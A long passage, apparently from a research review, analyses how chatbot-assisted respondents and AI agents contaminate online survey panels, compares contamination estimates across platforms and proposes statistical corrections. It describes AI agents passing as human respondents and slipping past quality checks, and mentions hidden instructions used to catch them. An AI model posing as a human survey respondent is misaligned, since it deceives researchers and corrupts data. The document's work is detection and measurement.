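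Xu and Malkin compared flagged and unflagged participants on nine closed opinion questions and found differences on six. Flagged participants were more likely to say they had operated a drone and had seen a delivery drone. They were more comfortable with a drone filming them in their bedroom and with companies combining data about their movements. They were less likely to support strict rules for data that drones collect, whether in public or private spaces.

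Xu and Malkin say they cannot tell whether these answers came from models or from indiscriminate clicking, and they did not test whether the differences were in the direction of the models' answers. They later had browser agents complete the survey 63 times and analysed how often the agents finished and whether they admitted to being AI, but they did not compare the agents' opinions with those of the flagged participants.

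Random clicking could produce all six differences. Four of the six options in the question about operating a drone are some form of "yes", so a random clicker would claim to have done it two thirds of the time. Two of the five options on bedroom filming express comfort, and only one of the four options on data rules is a legal requirement. Most people who read the questions have probably never flown a drone, dislike the idea of being filmed in their bedroom and want the law to protect their data. Random clicks would shift the results away from each of those answers.

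Comparing flagged with unflagged participants is also nearly the same as comparing two platforms. By the reported rates, 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 unflagged ones came from Prolific. The Mechanical Turk sample was younger, and 61% of it gave technology advice frequently or very frequently, compared with 25% of the Prolific sample. Younger people who often give technology advice might be more comfortable with drones even if none of them had used a chatbot.

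If careless clicking explains even part of the difference, it could make people and the model appear to agree less. Suppose 80% of unaided people and 90% of the model's answers support a legal requirement, so the true gap is 10 points. The table shows what happens if one respondent in ten uses a chatbot somewhere in the survey.

| How these respondents answer the closed question | Observed result | Agreement gap |
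|---|---|---|
| All copy the model | 81% | 9 |
| 64% copy the model and 36% click at random | 78.7% | 11.3 |
| All click at random | 74.5% | 15.5 |

In the middle row, the share of random clickers is the lower estimate from the comprehension check. The gap would widen even at a much smaller share, once more than about 15% of these respondents click at random, because a random clicker lowers the expected result by 55 points relative to an unaided person, while someone who copies the model raises it by 10. The same group could therefore bring written answers closer to the model's and move ratings further away.

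Whether answers move toward the model also depends on how respondents use the chatbot. Xu and Malkin told some of their agents that the user was strongly for or strongly against new technology. A respondent who instructs a chatbot this way may get back an exaggerated version of their own view instead of the model's usual answer.

A larger study has the same gap in its evidence. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) surveyed participants from seven platforms and 211 people in person. The survey included tests for AI agents, such as hidden instructions that only software would read. At the end, participants rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed a test rated it 2.47 on average, and those who passed rated it 1.04.

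On Mechanical Turk, the average rating was 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people surveyed in person. Removing everyone who had failed a test lowered it to 1.22, which was no longer statistically significantly different from the in-person average. The suspect answers therefore raised the average on this closed item. But people who use AI on surveys presumably find it more acceptable than others do, and would rate it higher even without a model's help. The published comparison is between participants who failed a test and those who passed, and does not include the agents' own ratings.

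There is some evidence that reading model-written text can change people's answers to closed questions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries emphasising either the benefits or the harms of an issue could sway readers. About 20% of participants were wrong about whether they had seen an AI summary, so respondents who look up a survey topic online may read model-written text without realising it. However, the researchers chose which side each summary took, so the study does not show that survey respondents move toward the answer a model gives by default.

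*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* argues that even modest contamination can shift estimates of public opinion and make attitudes appear less extreme. The spread of the ratings might help to show whether a panel's average has moved to the middle because respondents copied a model or because they clicked at random. A random clicker on a five-point scale picks an end point 40% of the time, whereas a model that favours moderate answers would rarely pick one. Copying should therefore produce fewer extreme ratings than random clicking. Movement toward the model on closed opinion questions is plausible but has not yet been demonstrated.

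### Respondents who say yes to everything

Survey data contained errors that leaned in one direction before chatbots existed. The bogus respondents that Pew Research Center found in opt-in samples tend to answer yes to yes-or-no questions, whatever the topic. Pew finds few such respondents in randomly recruited samples, because people can't volunteer for them.

The errors are worst for rare attitudes and behaviours. If 2% of people have done something and 5% of a sample are bogus respondents who all say yes, the survey reports 6.9%, more than three times the true figure. Mistaken "no" answers can offset few of these false claims because so few people have done it.

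Bogus respondents also disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. Pew suggests that they may do this to qualify for surveys that need more people from those groups, or may simply say yes when asked whether they are Hispanic. In a 2023 study, the errors for these groups were on average nearly twice as large as for the whole population. Researchers who compare a model with young or Hispanic respondents may therefore be using a much less accurate baseline than the full sample.

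Pew's findings also offer another explanation for some of the differences between flagged and unflagged participants. People who say yes to everything would claim to have flown a drone and seen one make a delivery, as Xu and Malkin's flagged participants did.

### What a direct test would measure

A researcher could settle the question for closed items by giving a chatbot to a random half of the participants. For each item, the researcher would subtract the unaided group's result from the assisted group's and compare this *shift* with the model's pull. If the assisted group partly copied the model, the shift would be roughly the same fraction of the pull on every item. The three invented items from earlier show that the choice of items matters.

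| Item | Unaided people | Model | Shift if everyone in the assisted group copies | Shift if everyone in it clicks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 90% | +50 | +10 |
| B | 70% | 20% | −50 | −20 |
| C | 60% | 90% | +30 | −10 |

On items A and B, random clicking moves the result in the same direction as copying, so a researcher who used only such items could mistake carelessness for the model's influence. On item C, random clicking and copying move the result in opposite directions. A good test would include many items like C, where people already lean the same way as the model but less strongly.

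Sampling error can also create a false result. If the unaided group's figure for an item is 3 points too low, both the shift and the pull come out 3 points too high. Across many items, the two would then appear to rise and fall together even if the assisted group had ignored the chatbot. The researcher can avoid this by splitting the unaided group in two and calculating the shift from one half and the pull from the other.

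## How many respondents use language models, and whether panels share the effect

The shift in a human baseline depends on how many answers come from a model and what those answers are. On item A, where the model's figure is 50 points above people's, each percentage point of contamination adds half a point to the baseline. Estimates of the contamination rate range from 1% or less to more than 80%, largely because researchers have counted different things on different platforms.

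### What donated ChatGPT histories show

Sehgal and colleagues made the most direct count by matching donated ChatGPT histories to Prolific records. Their data cover 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

The researchers looked for ChatGPT messages sent while a study was under way and found them during 12,564 submissions, or 1.76%. A language model then classified these exchanges by whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer, and it marked 7,100 submissions as assisted, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The lead author coded 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the classifier on 88. Classification errors can't have hidden much use of these ChatGPT accounts, because the rate would be only 1.76% even if ChatGPT had helped in every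 overlapping submission.

The rate showed no detectable rise over more than three years. Twenty-one of the 408 workers (5%) made 64% of the assisted submissions, an average of more than 200 each. Without them the rate would have been 0.40%. Of all 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions.

Some of the more alarming figures are high because they count everyone who has ever used a model, including people who rarely do. In the survey of about 800 Prolific users described earlier, about a third had used a model on open-ended questions at some time, but Stanford GSB reports that fewer than 10% did so very frequently. Even if a third of respondents have used a model at some time, models could have helped with just 1% of submissions.

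Self-reports may also be too low. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed another 2,500 Prolific workers. They asked some directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11% said yes. The rest saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody had to admit to using AI. By comparing the counts for lists with and without the statement about AI, the researchers estimated that 14% had used it. About 63% of workers in this sample use ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, the same share as among the donors, the figure for all workers would be at least 43%. Forgetting may explain part of the gap, because the donors averaged about 1,700 submissions each and many had used ChatGPT on only a few.

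### What the 1% leaves out

The 1% is a share of submissions, not of answers to a particular item. Most answers in an assisted submission were probably the worker's own. Among assisted submissions with more than one exchange, the time between the first and last ChatGPT messages covered a median of 29% of the study.

ChatGPT helped with a bounded answer in half of the assisted submissions, or roughly 0.5% of all submissions. If nearly every study contains closed questions, the average contamination rate on those questions was at most about 0.5%.

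Other features of the data make the 1% too low. The researchers saw only ChatGPT use, and 76.5% of the donors used another chatbot more than once a month. If other chatbots supplied as many answers as ChatGPT, the rate would be 2%. A gradual switch to those chatbots could also hide a rise in total use. The 712,930 submissions include studies that workers abandoned or were screened out of, which contribute little to results.

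Sampling only weekly ChatGPT users, by contrast, raises the estimate. If the 37% of workers who use it less often never used it on a study, the rate for the whole platform would be about 0.6%.

Who agreed to take part could matter more. Of 2,884 eligible people, 767 donated a ChatGPT history, and 425 of those also supplied their Prolific records. Someone who earns money by having a chatbot complete studies has a reason to refuse. Sehgal and colleagues found that donors who withheld their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much overall as those who supplied them. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the two groups used it equally often during studies, and it leaves out everyone who never donated a history.

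### How a rate of 1% compares with sampling error

If 1% of respondents use a language model, the observed result on item A is 40.5% instead of 40%. The standard error for a sample of 1,000 is about 1.5 points, three times the bias. A 95% confidence interval would still contain the true figure about 94% of the time, so a researcher with one such panel has little reason to worry.

Pooling reduces the standard error but not the bias. With *n* respondents in total, the two are equal when

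n = f(1 − f) / [ε(g − f)]²

For item A at a rate of 0.01, this is 0.24/0.005², or 9,600 respondents. Ten panels of 1,000 would be enough to pass it.

| Contamination rate | Bias on item A (points) | Pooled sample at which bias equals the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 38,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 9,600 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 2,400 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 384 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 96 |

The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the rate, so if the rate could be anywhere from 1% to 2%, the required sample is uncertain by a factor of four. With 9,600 respondents and a rate of 1%, the 95% interval contains the true figure only about 83% of the time. These figures are for the mean. The median of several panels is noisier, and with seven equal panels its standard error falls to half a point only at about 14,000 respondents in total.

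A bias can exceed sampling error and still be too small to change a conclusion. In the forum study from the first section, a contamination rate of 1% would reduce the Claude models' average gap from 28 points to 27.7. The rate would have to be about 11% to reduce it to the 25 points of the best GPT models.

### What the higher estimates count

Some studies report rates of 11% or more, mostly for particular tasks. According to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), Veselovsky and colleagues found that up to 24% of crowd workers summarising text used a model even after being asked not to. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to one third for crowd work with a lot of text. Sehgal and colleagues say these figures don't conflict with their own result, because model use can be common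 on a few tasks and rare across all the work that people do. But a researcher who collects long written justifications of moral judgements is running one of the tasks where it is common, so the platform-wide average is the wrong guide to model use in that study.

Sean Westwood and Samuel Frederick (2026) used typing speed and pasting to estimate that 4.4% of respondents on one platform used language models. They projected that assistance at this rate would inflate a survey result by 2.3 points. In the contamination model, this implies a pull of about 52 points, nearly the same as on item A. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis. They also think the estimate is too high for ordinary research, because nothing indicates that the audit used established methods of discouraging and detecting assistance.

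The rate of about 9% reported earlier from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* came from keystroke data. Copying or pasting alone is weaker evidence of chatbot use, because people also copy text for unrelated reasons. Rilla and colleagues recorded copying or pasting by 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot.

Two further studies compared platforms. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Andrew Gordon of Prolific, David Rothschild and colleagues looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents recruited in 13 conditions from 10 platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer on every other platform. Zhang and colleagues counted anyone who failed at least one of five tests for AI. Their rates ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among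 people tested in person.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific submissions by weekly ChatGPT users in which ChatGPT supplied part of an answer | 1% |
| Westwood and Frederick | Respondents on one platform with suspicious typing or pasting | 4.4% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Crowd workers who used a model on a writing task although asked not to | up to 24% |
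| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents flagged as agents | 1% or less; 11–16% on Mechanical Turk |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed at least one of five tests | 6–41% |

None of these figures measures the share of answers to a closed opinion question that are contaminated. A person who fails a test may have pasted one paragraph but chosen every rating unaided. Zhang and colleagues also warn that some people could fail because they looked up answers, and that their tests may miss people who only consult a chatbot. In their preprint, Gordon and colleagues mention evidence of such consultation, particularly on open-ended or difficult items, but their figures of 1% and 16% cover only agents.

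### The dispute over agents

Much of the public argument is about agents. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes a program he built that completed surveys with coherent answers and passed standard quality checks. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person. He also writes that AI fraud is probably occurring but that nobody has measured its extent precisely.

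Rothschild and colleagues agree that the concern is legitimate but say Westwood has not shown that it is happening at scale. An agent that completes a survey from a link it was given has done much less than one that joins a panel, keeps its account in good standing and takes many surveys undetected. They also distinguish both cases from a person who asks a chatbot for help, and argue that Westwood and others treat all three as one danger.

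The critics have a stake in the answer, since two of the five have the ties to Prolific mentioned earlier, which they declare in their paper. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* rejected the paper in May 2026. Prolific also funded the comparison of 10 platforms, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood declined an invitation to join that study. He points out that Prolific has not let outside researchers examine the tool that flagged agents, so they can't verify its results. Rothschild and colleagues likewise criticize Westwood for withholding his program's code.

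Gordon told Retraction Watch that the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI programs and all 124 completed by people. Those 125 came from only five programs, so the test is weak evidence of how the tool would handle others. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, and researchers who do not filter this way could encounter more agents.

Prolific's public position, stated by its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, in *The AI agent debate in online research* (2026), is that the threat is closer to hypothesis than to observed fact on the platforms researchers use. Gordon likewise calls the danger overblown in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*. Neither piece adds data to the preprint.

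Better support comes from people with no declared ties to Prolific. Sehgal and colleagues report no competing interests and list no funding from the company. Zhang and colleagues found that Prolific's failure rate did not differ significantly from that of people tested in person. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) interpret the same study as confirming that bots have significantly penetrated every major platform, but the Prolific result does not support a claim that broad.

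Present evidence supports both Westwood's account of what agents can do and his critics' finding that few agents appear on most research platforms. The critics' finding could become outdated quickly. Gordon himself told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

A high rate of automated responses does not necessarily bring people's measured answers closer to the model's. The responses that Gordon and colleagues flagged on Mechanical Turk looked more like those of traditional scripted bots than those of language models. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran through the survey did better than people on nearly all quality measures. Scripted bots resemble the random clickers from earlier sections, who can either widen or narrow an agreement gap.

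### What could give panels the same shift

A shared shift requires some contamination in every panel, and several ordinary features of survey research could produce it. For example, the same people may belong to several panels. *Public opinion trends in American society* describes how panels rely on professional respondents, who take many surveys over time, and notes that members of opt-in panels tend to take more surveys than members of randomly recruited ones. If one of the 21 heavy users in Sehgal and colleagues' data joined five panels, all five would gain a respondent who answers with a language model's help.

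Payment decisions do little to remove such people. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. Sixty of the assisted submissions with a payment decision came from studies whose instructions explicitly banned AI, and researchers paid all 60 workers. A heavy user can therefore keep a good record and qualify for studies that require one.

These data cover only Prolific, so they don't show how often heavy users on one platform also work on another. But panels with no members in common can still shift in the same way if some people in each copy answers from a chatbot.

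Providers may also sell access to the same people. Gordon and colleagues distinguish companies that run their own panels from hybrid networks and from marketplaces, which combine respondents from other suppliers. Zhang and colleagues bought their Mechanical Turk sample through CloudResearch. A researcher who bought one Mechanical Turk sample through CloudResearch and another directly from Amazon would be using two providers that draw on the same source.

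This can stop the median from correcting for contamination. Suppose two panels are clean and a third has a contamination rate of 0.40. Their results on item A are 40%, 40% and 60%, so the median is 40%. If the researcher adds two more providers that buy from the same pool as the third, the results become 40%, 40%, 60%, 60% and 60%, and the median rises to 60%. The contaminated pool now supplies most of the results, although the number of independent sources has not changed.

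The panels also normally share a questionnaire, which the researcher controls. Sehgal and colleagues found more assistance in longer and better-paid studies, and Gordon and colleagues found signs of it on difficult items. A long questionnaire with hard questions could therefore raise the rate of assistance in every panel, even if the providers recruit differently.

### Whether the chatbots have to agree

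Respondents in different panels may use different chatbots. For delegated answers, the shift in a panel is

shift = ε × (average answer of the chatbots − people's answer)

where the average gives each chatbot a weight equal to its share of the assisted answers. Suppose half of these answers on item A come from a model that says "acceptable" 90% of the time, 30% from one that does so 80% of the time, and 20% from one that does so 40% of the time. The average is 77%, which is 37 points above people. At a contamination rate of 0.10, the result rises by 3.7 points instead of 5.

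Every panel with this rate of use and this mix of chatbots rises by the same 3.7 points, even though the chatbots give different answers. Panels can therefore share a shift as long as their members use roughly the same products in roughly the same proportions. That is plausible, since 63% of a broad Prolific sample use ChatGPT every week. The shift is smaller when the chatbots lean in different directions, because their effects partly cancel.

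The earlier evidence on whether language models lean the same way was mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and the labelling experiment suggest that they do, but the study of security surveys does not. Also, models that choose the same wrong answer to a factual question may not share opinions.

In the forum study, a council combining several models still differed from people's moral judgements by an average of 22 points, not much less than the GPT and Claude models did. If the models erred in unrelated directions, combining them should have brought their verdicts much closer to people's. This suggests that the models departed from people in the same direction on many dilemmas, although the result also depends on how the researchers combined them.

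Tchernichovski and Jacoby note that AI outputs vary far less than human ones, since widely used agents are often near-identical copies. Copies of one model would certainly pull respondents' answers in the same direction. It is less clear how far models from different companies would do so on closed moral questions, but a researcher can check by giving the questionnaire to each popular chatbot.

### What the differences between platforms imply

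Contamination rates differ widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin, for example, flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. The median across pooled panels can recover the human baseline only if most of the panels are nearly clean, and the two platform comparisons above lead to different conclusions about whether they are.

Gordon and colleagues' figures imply that agents would shift the median less than the mean. Nine of their ten platforms had agent rates of 1% or less, so agents would move the median on item A by at most half a point. If those nine were at 1% and Mechanical Turk at 16%, the mean would move by about 1.25 points. People who consult a chatbot would increase both shifts.

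The next table gives a deliberately pessimistic reading of Zhang and colleagues' results, in which everyone who failed, apart from false alarms, answered item A as the model would. The false-alarm rate is taken to be 2.4%, the share of people tested in person who failed, so a failure rate of 6% implies contamination of (6 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4), or 3.7%.

| Platform | Failed at least one test | Implied contamination | Shift on item A (points) |
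|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 3.7% | 1.8 |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6.4% | 3.2 |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 8.6% | 4.3 |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 9.6% | 4.8 |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12.2% | 6.1 |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 17.6% | 8.8 |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% | 39.5% | 19.8 |

The median shift is 4.8 points, compared with 7.0 for the mean and 5.4 for a trimmed mean that drops one platform from each end. The median is the best of the three but is still too high, because the shifts increase gradually from platform to platform instead of being near zero on all but one.

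These shifts are probably overestimates. Some people who failed a test may have chosen their ratings themselves, and bots that click at random would move item A only a fifth as much as a model does. The samples were also small, with 76 to 205 respondents per platform. The 11.8% failure rate on Cint Theorem, for example, represents nine people, so the true order of the platforms in the middle of the table could easily be different.

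The contrast between platforms may be shrinking. Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk, the most contaminated source in all three comparisons, would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so many researchers will no longer have access to it. Without Mechanical Turk, the mean shift in the table falls from 7.0 points to 4.8, while the median falls only from 4.8 to 4.6, so the median's advantage came almost entirely from limiting that platform's influence.

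## Methods that use the known direction of the error

The source of contamination in a dataset is usually unknown, but when the contaminating answers come from language models, researchers can give the same questionnaire to the popular chatbots. The replies provide an estimate of G, the distribution of the contaminating answers, and show the direction in which it shifts the answers to each item. The median and the trimmed mean do not use this information. Methods that do use it also need additional information, such as a limit on the contamination rate, panels with different contamination rates, or a sample known to be clean.

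### Bounds on the human baseline

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, object that robust estimators return a single number when many different populations could have produced the same data. They instead work out the whole range of values that fit the data, given a stated maximum error rate. The published version, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995), adds that these bounds provide information that robust estimation does not.

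Let *p* again be the observed share of "acceptable" answers, *f* the share among unaided people, and ε_max the highest contamination rate the researcher considers possible. If G could be anything, then

(p − ε_max) / (1 − ε_max) ≤ f ≤ p / (1 − ε_max)

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. At the lower limit every contaminating answer is "acceptable", and at the upper limit none is. On item A, where the observed share is 45%, a maximum rate of 0.15 gives a range of 35.3% to 52.9%.

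Knowing the direction of the error removes the upper part of this range. If chatbots say "acceptable" more often than people do, contamination can only have raised the result, so the share of people who say "acceptable" is at most 45%. Knowing that chatbots say it 90% of the time also raises the lower limit.

| What the researcher knows about G | Human share on item A | True agreement gap |
|---|---|---|
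| Nothing | 35.3% to 52.9% | 37.1 to 54.7 points |
| Its share is higher than people's | 35.3% to 45.0% | 45.0 to 54.7 points |
| Its share is 90% | 37.1% to 45.0% | 45.0 to 52.9 points |

Because the error is known to shrink the gap, the true gap is at least the observed 45 points. If respondents' chatbots answer as the evaluated model does, the true gap equals the observed gap divided by 1 − ε. At a rate ε of 0.15, the true gap is 45/0.85, or 52.9 points.

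These ranges apply to people who answered without help, and to the whole panel only if assisted respondents would otherwise have answered like everyone else. Without that assumption, Horowitz and Manski's limits for the whole panel are *p* − ε_max and *p* + ε_max, here 30% and 60%. If chatbots are known to answer "acceptable" 90% of the time, the range narrows to between 31.5% and 46.5%. The upper limit is slightly above the observed 45% because all the assisted respondents might have said "acceptable" on their own, compared with 90% of the chatbots' answers.

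The method can give wide ranges when nothing is known about the errors. Horowitz and Manski applied it to American household incomes for 1989, where the Census Bureau had filled in missing data for up to 12.1% of households. In the bureau's figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. The true share could be from 44.8% to 58.6% among households that reported their income in full, and from 39.4% to 63.6% among all households.

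For ratings on a scale, the researcher can apply the same reasoning by replacing the median with a different percentile. In the earlier example of 1,000 ratings, the model's 100 all lay above the median, so the middle unaided rating is about the 450th lowest overall. At a contamination rate of 0.10, the researcher should therefore use the 45th percentile. Without knowing the direction of the error, the researcher could say only that the unaided median lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles.

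Horowitz and Manski argue that without a maximum contamination rate, nobody can tell how far the median is from the truth. Their argument applies to a researcher who may prefer the ordinary median because it doesn't require such a limit.

With several panels, each result is an upper limit on the human share for an item like A, so the lowest result is the most informative. In the five-panel example with contamination rates from 0 to 0.60, the lowest result is 40% and the median is 45%. But the lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low. If five clean panels had 1,000 respondents each, the lowest result would be about 1.8 points below the true share on average, or about 3.9 points below if the panels also differed for ordinary reasons with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest result is better used as an upper limit, with a margin for error, than as an estimate.

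### Correcting for an assumed rate

If the contamination rate is known, the researcher can subtract the model's answers. Rearranging the mixture equation gives

f = (p − εg) / (1 − ε)

where *g* is the chatbots' share of "acceptable" answers. At a rate of 0.10, item A gives (0.45 − 0.09)/0.90, or 40%.

The same subtraction works on each category of a rating scale. In the earlier seven-point example, contamination at a rate of 0.20 moved the median from 3 to 4. All the model's ratings were 6, so the researcher would subtract 20 percentage points from that category's share and then divide every category's share by 0.80. This would recover the unaided distribution, whose median is 3.

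A single item is not enough to determine both ε and *f*, because many pairs of values produce the same observed result. All the pairs below give 45% on item A.

| Contamination rate | Human share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% |
| 0.05 | 42.6% |
| 0.10 | 40.0% |
| 0.20 | 33.8% |
| 0.50 | 0% |

Asking more questions does not solve this by itself. With 20 items that have the same contamination rate, the researcher observes 20 shares but has 21 unknowns (the rate and the 20 human shares).

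Some items limit the rate, however. If the chatbots always choose an answer that only 4% of respondents give, at most 4% of the answers to that item can have come from chatbots. A researcher could include a few questions on which people and chatbots almost never agree. The limit applies to other items only if respondents are equally likely to ask a chatbot for help with them.

The correction also depends on an accurate *g*. Asking one chatbot 200 times is enough to make sampling error negligible, since an error of 2 points in *g* changes the corrected result by only about 0.2 points at a contamination rate of 0.10. A larger error can arise if respondents use other chatbots or word their requests differently. Suppose the true share is 40% and the researcher assumes that *g* is 90%, but respondents' chatbots answer "acceptable" 70% of the time. The observed share is then 43%, and the correction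 gives 37.8%, so an overestimate of 3 points becomes an underestimate of 2.2 points. If respondents' chatbots answer "acceptable" only 20% of the time, the observed share is 38%, and the correction lowers it to 32.2%, much further from the true share.

If the assumed contamination rate ε is correct, the correction helps as long as the assumed chatbot answers differ from the actual ones by less than 1 − ε times the difference between the actual chatbot answers and people's answers. Researchers can test this by asking several chatbots and varying the instructions, for example by giving an age and gender or asking for an answer that sounds human.

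Assuming too high a contamination rate does about as much harm as ignoring contamination. If the true rate is 0.05, item A's observed share is 42.5%, which is 2.5 points too high. Correcting for a rate of 0.10 gives 37.2%, which is 2.8 points too low. Many panels may have rates near 1%, so a correction for 10% could easily make people and the model look further apart than they are.

### Extrapolating to a rate of zero

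When panels have different contamination rates, a researcher can use the differences between their results to estimate what a clean panel would report, even if none of the panels is clean. The researcher measures each panel's contamination rate, fits a straight line to the results against those rates, and reads off the line's value at a rate of zero. On item A, the results from the five-panel example lie exactly on the line 0.40 + 0.50ε, which gives 40% at ε = 0.

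The method tolerates some errors in measuring contamination but not others. The table fits the line with three imperfect or perfect detectors.

| Detector | Measured rates | Line's value at a rate of 0 | Line's value at a rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 | 40% | 90% |
| Misses 40% of cases in every panel | 0, 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.36 | 40% | 123% |
| Adds 4 points in every panel | 0.04, 0.09, 0.14, 0.19, 0.64 | 38% | 88% |

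If the detector misses a constant share of cases, the line becomes steeper but still gives 40% at a measured rate of zero. If the detector wrongly flags a constant 4% of respondents, even a clean panel has a measured rate of 0.04, so reading the line at zero extrapolates too far. The researcher can fix this by reading the line at 0.04. A supervised group can supply that figure, as in the earlier comparison of seven platforms.

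The line's value at a rate of 1 should match the chatbots' answer, because such a panel would consist entirely of their answers. The second detector's 123% is impossible for a share, so the researcher would know there were missed cases or some other problem. The third detector's 88% is so close to 90% that the researcher would probably not notice a problem.

Errors that vary randomly between panels make the line too flat. A line with 80% of the true slope would give 41.8% at a rate of zero. With five panels of 1,000 respondents each, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 points from sampling alone. This rises to about 2 points if the panels also differ for ordinary reasons with a standard deviation of 3 points.

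The method fails if people in the more contaminated panels hold different opinions from people in the less contaminated ones. Suppose one panel has a contamination rate of 0.05 and an unaided share of 40%, while another has a rate of 0.20 and an unaided share of 46%, perhaps because its members are younger. They report 42.5% and 54.8%. The line through these results gives 38.4% at a contamination rate of zero, which is lower than the unaided share in either panel.

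Varying contamination within one panel avoids this problem. A researcher could randomly assign respondents to a version of the survey that makes chatbot use easy or difficult. If the contamination rates are 0.12 and 0.04, the results are 46% and 42%, and extending the line through them to zero contamination again gives 40%. The two groups contain similar people, so only chatbot use should differ. The comparison would still be wrong if the more difficult version changed how carefully people answer, or if some people given that version retyped the chatbot's answers without being detected.

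### The same problem in genetics

Mendelian randomization, described earlier, has a method much like this one. Geneticists use the term pleiotropy for the unintended effects that can bias a genetic variant's estimate. In *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments*, Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess (2015) treat the variants as separate studies in a meta-analysis. They call pleiotropy "directional" when these effects do not balance around zero. This is the same as the distinction between directional and symmetric contamination.

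MR-Egger adapts a test for bias in published studies. It plots each genetic variant's association with the outcome against its association with the exposure, such as cholesterol, and fits a line that need not pass through the origin. The slope estimates the effect of the exposure, and the value at zero estimates the variants' average effect on the outcome through other routes. In a survey, panels replace variants, and each panel's contamination rate replaces the association with the exposure. The researcher wants the value at zero, which estimates the human baseline. The slope estimates how much answers shift toward the model's as contamination rises.

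MR-Egger can give the right answer in large samples even if every variant is invalid, but the size of the variants' unintended effects must be unrelated to the strength of their associations with the exposure. The equivalent condition for panels is that their unaided opinions are unrelated to their contamination rates. This condition fails when contaminated panels contain different kinds of people from other panels.

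In their 2016 paper on the weighted median, Bowden and colleagues simulated cases where this condition holds and cases where it fails. The table shows the average estimates with 20,000 participants and 25 variants, each of which had a 30% chance of being invalid. All the unintended effects were positive, and the true effect was zero.

| Method | Condition holds | Condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.404 | 0.427 |
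| Weighted median | 0.115 | 0.428 |
| Penalised weighted median | 0.177 | 0.321 |
| MR-Egger | 0.016 | 0.697 |

When the condition holds, the weighted median reduces one-sided bias but does not remove it, even though most variants are valid. The penalty makes the estimate worse in this case because the invalid variants resemble one another, so the method often keeps them and discards valid ones. MR-Egger is almost unbiased when its condition holds but has the largest error when that condition fails. It is also imprecise, with an average standard error of 0.467 in the first column, compared with 0.080 for the weighted median.

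According to *Causal inference in health and disease*, MR-Egger is unreliable with few variants, and according to *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes*, single influential points can distort it. Both weaknesses would matter with only a few panels. In the five-panel example, the panel with a rate of 0.60 almost entirely determines the slope. A researcher should refit the line without that panel to see whether the value at zero changes.

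Hartwig, Davey Smith and Bowden (2017), in *Robust inference in summary data Mendelian randomization*, developed the mode-based method, which takes the most common estimate. For it to work, the valid variants must outnumber any group of invalid variants that share the same bias. If all the invalid variants share one bias, this means most variants must be valid, but if every bias is different, two valid variants that agree can be enough. In the paper's example, the method works with six of eight variants invalid, but fails once three of those six share the same bias.

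Hartwig and colleagues also simulated 30 variants with one-sided biases of varying size and a true effect of zero. With half of the variants invalid, the average estimate was 0.168 for the weighted median and 0.040 for the mode. With 70% invalid, the averages rose to 0.433 and 0.294. The mode could therefore outperform the median across panels if contamination rates vary widely, but it offers little extra protection if most panels have similar rates.

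### Clean samples as anchors

A sample known to be free of chatbot answers can serve as an *anchor* for other samples. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* recommends planning each part of data collection around the evidence it is meant to provide. A researcher might follow this advice by using a small supervised sample to estimate the human baseline and larger online panels to compare groups or test question wording.

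Supervision takes staff time, so these samples are usually small. With 200 people, the standard error on item A is about 3.5 points. A pool of 10,000 online respondents has a standard error of 0.5 points, but its bias grows by half a point for each percentage point of contamination. Used alone, the small sample has a lower expected squared error than the pool only if the pool's contamination rate exceeds about 7%.

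People may also give more socially acceptable answers when someone is watching. Language models tend to do the same on sensitive questions, so supervision could itself move the anchor toward the models' answers. Letting people answer privately on a supplied computer without internet access would reduce this risk.

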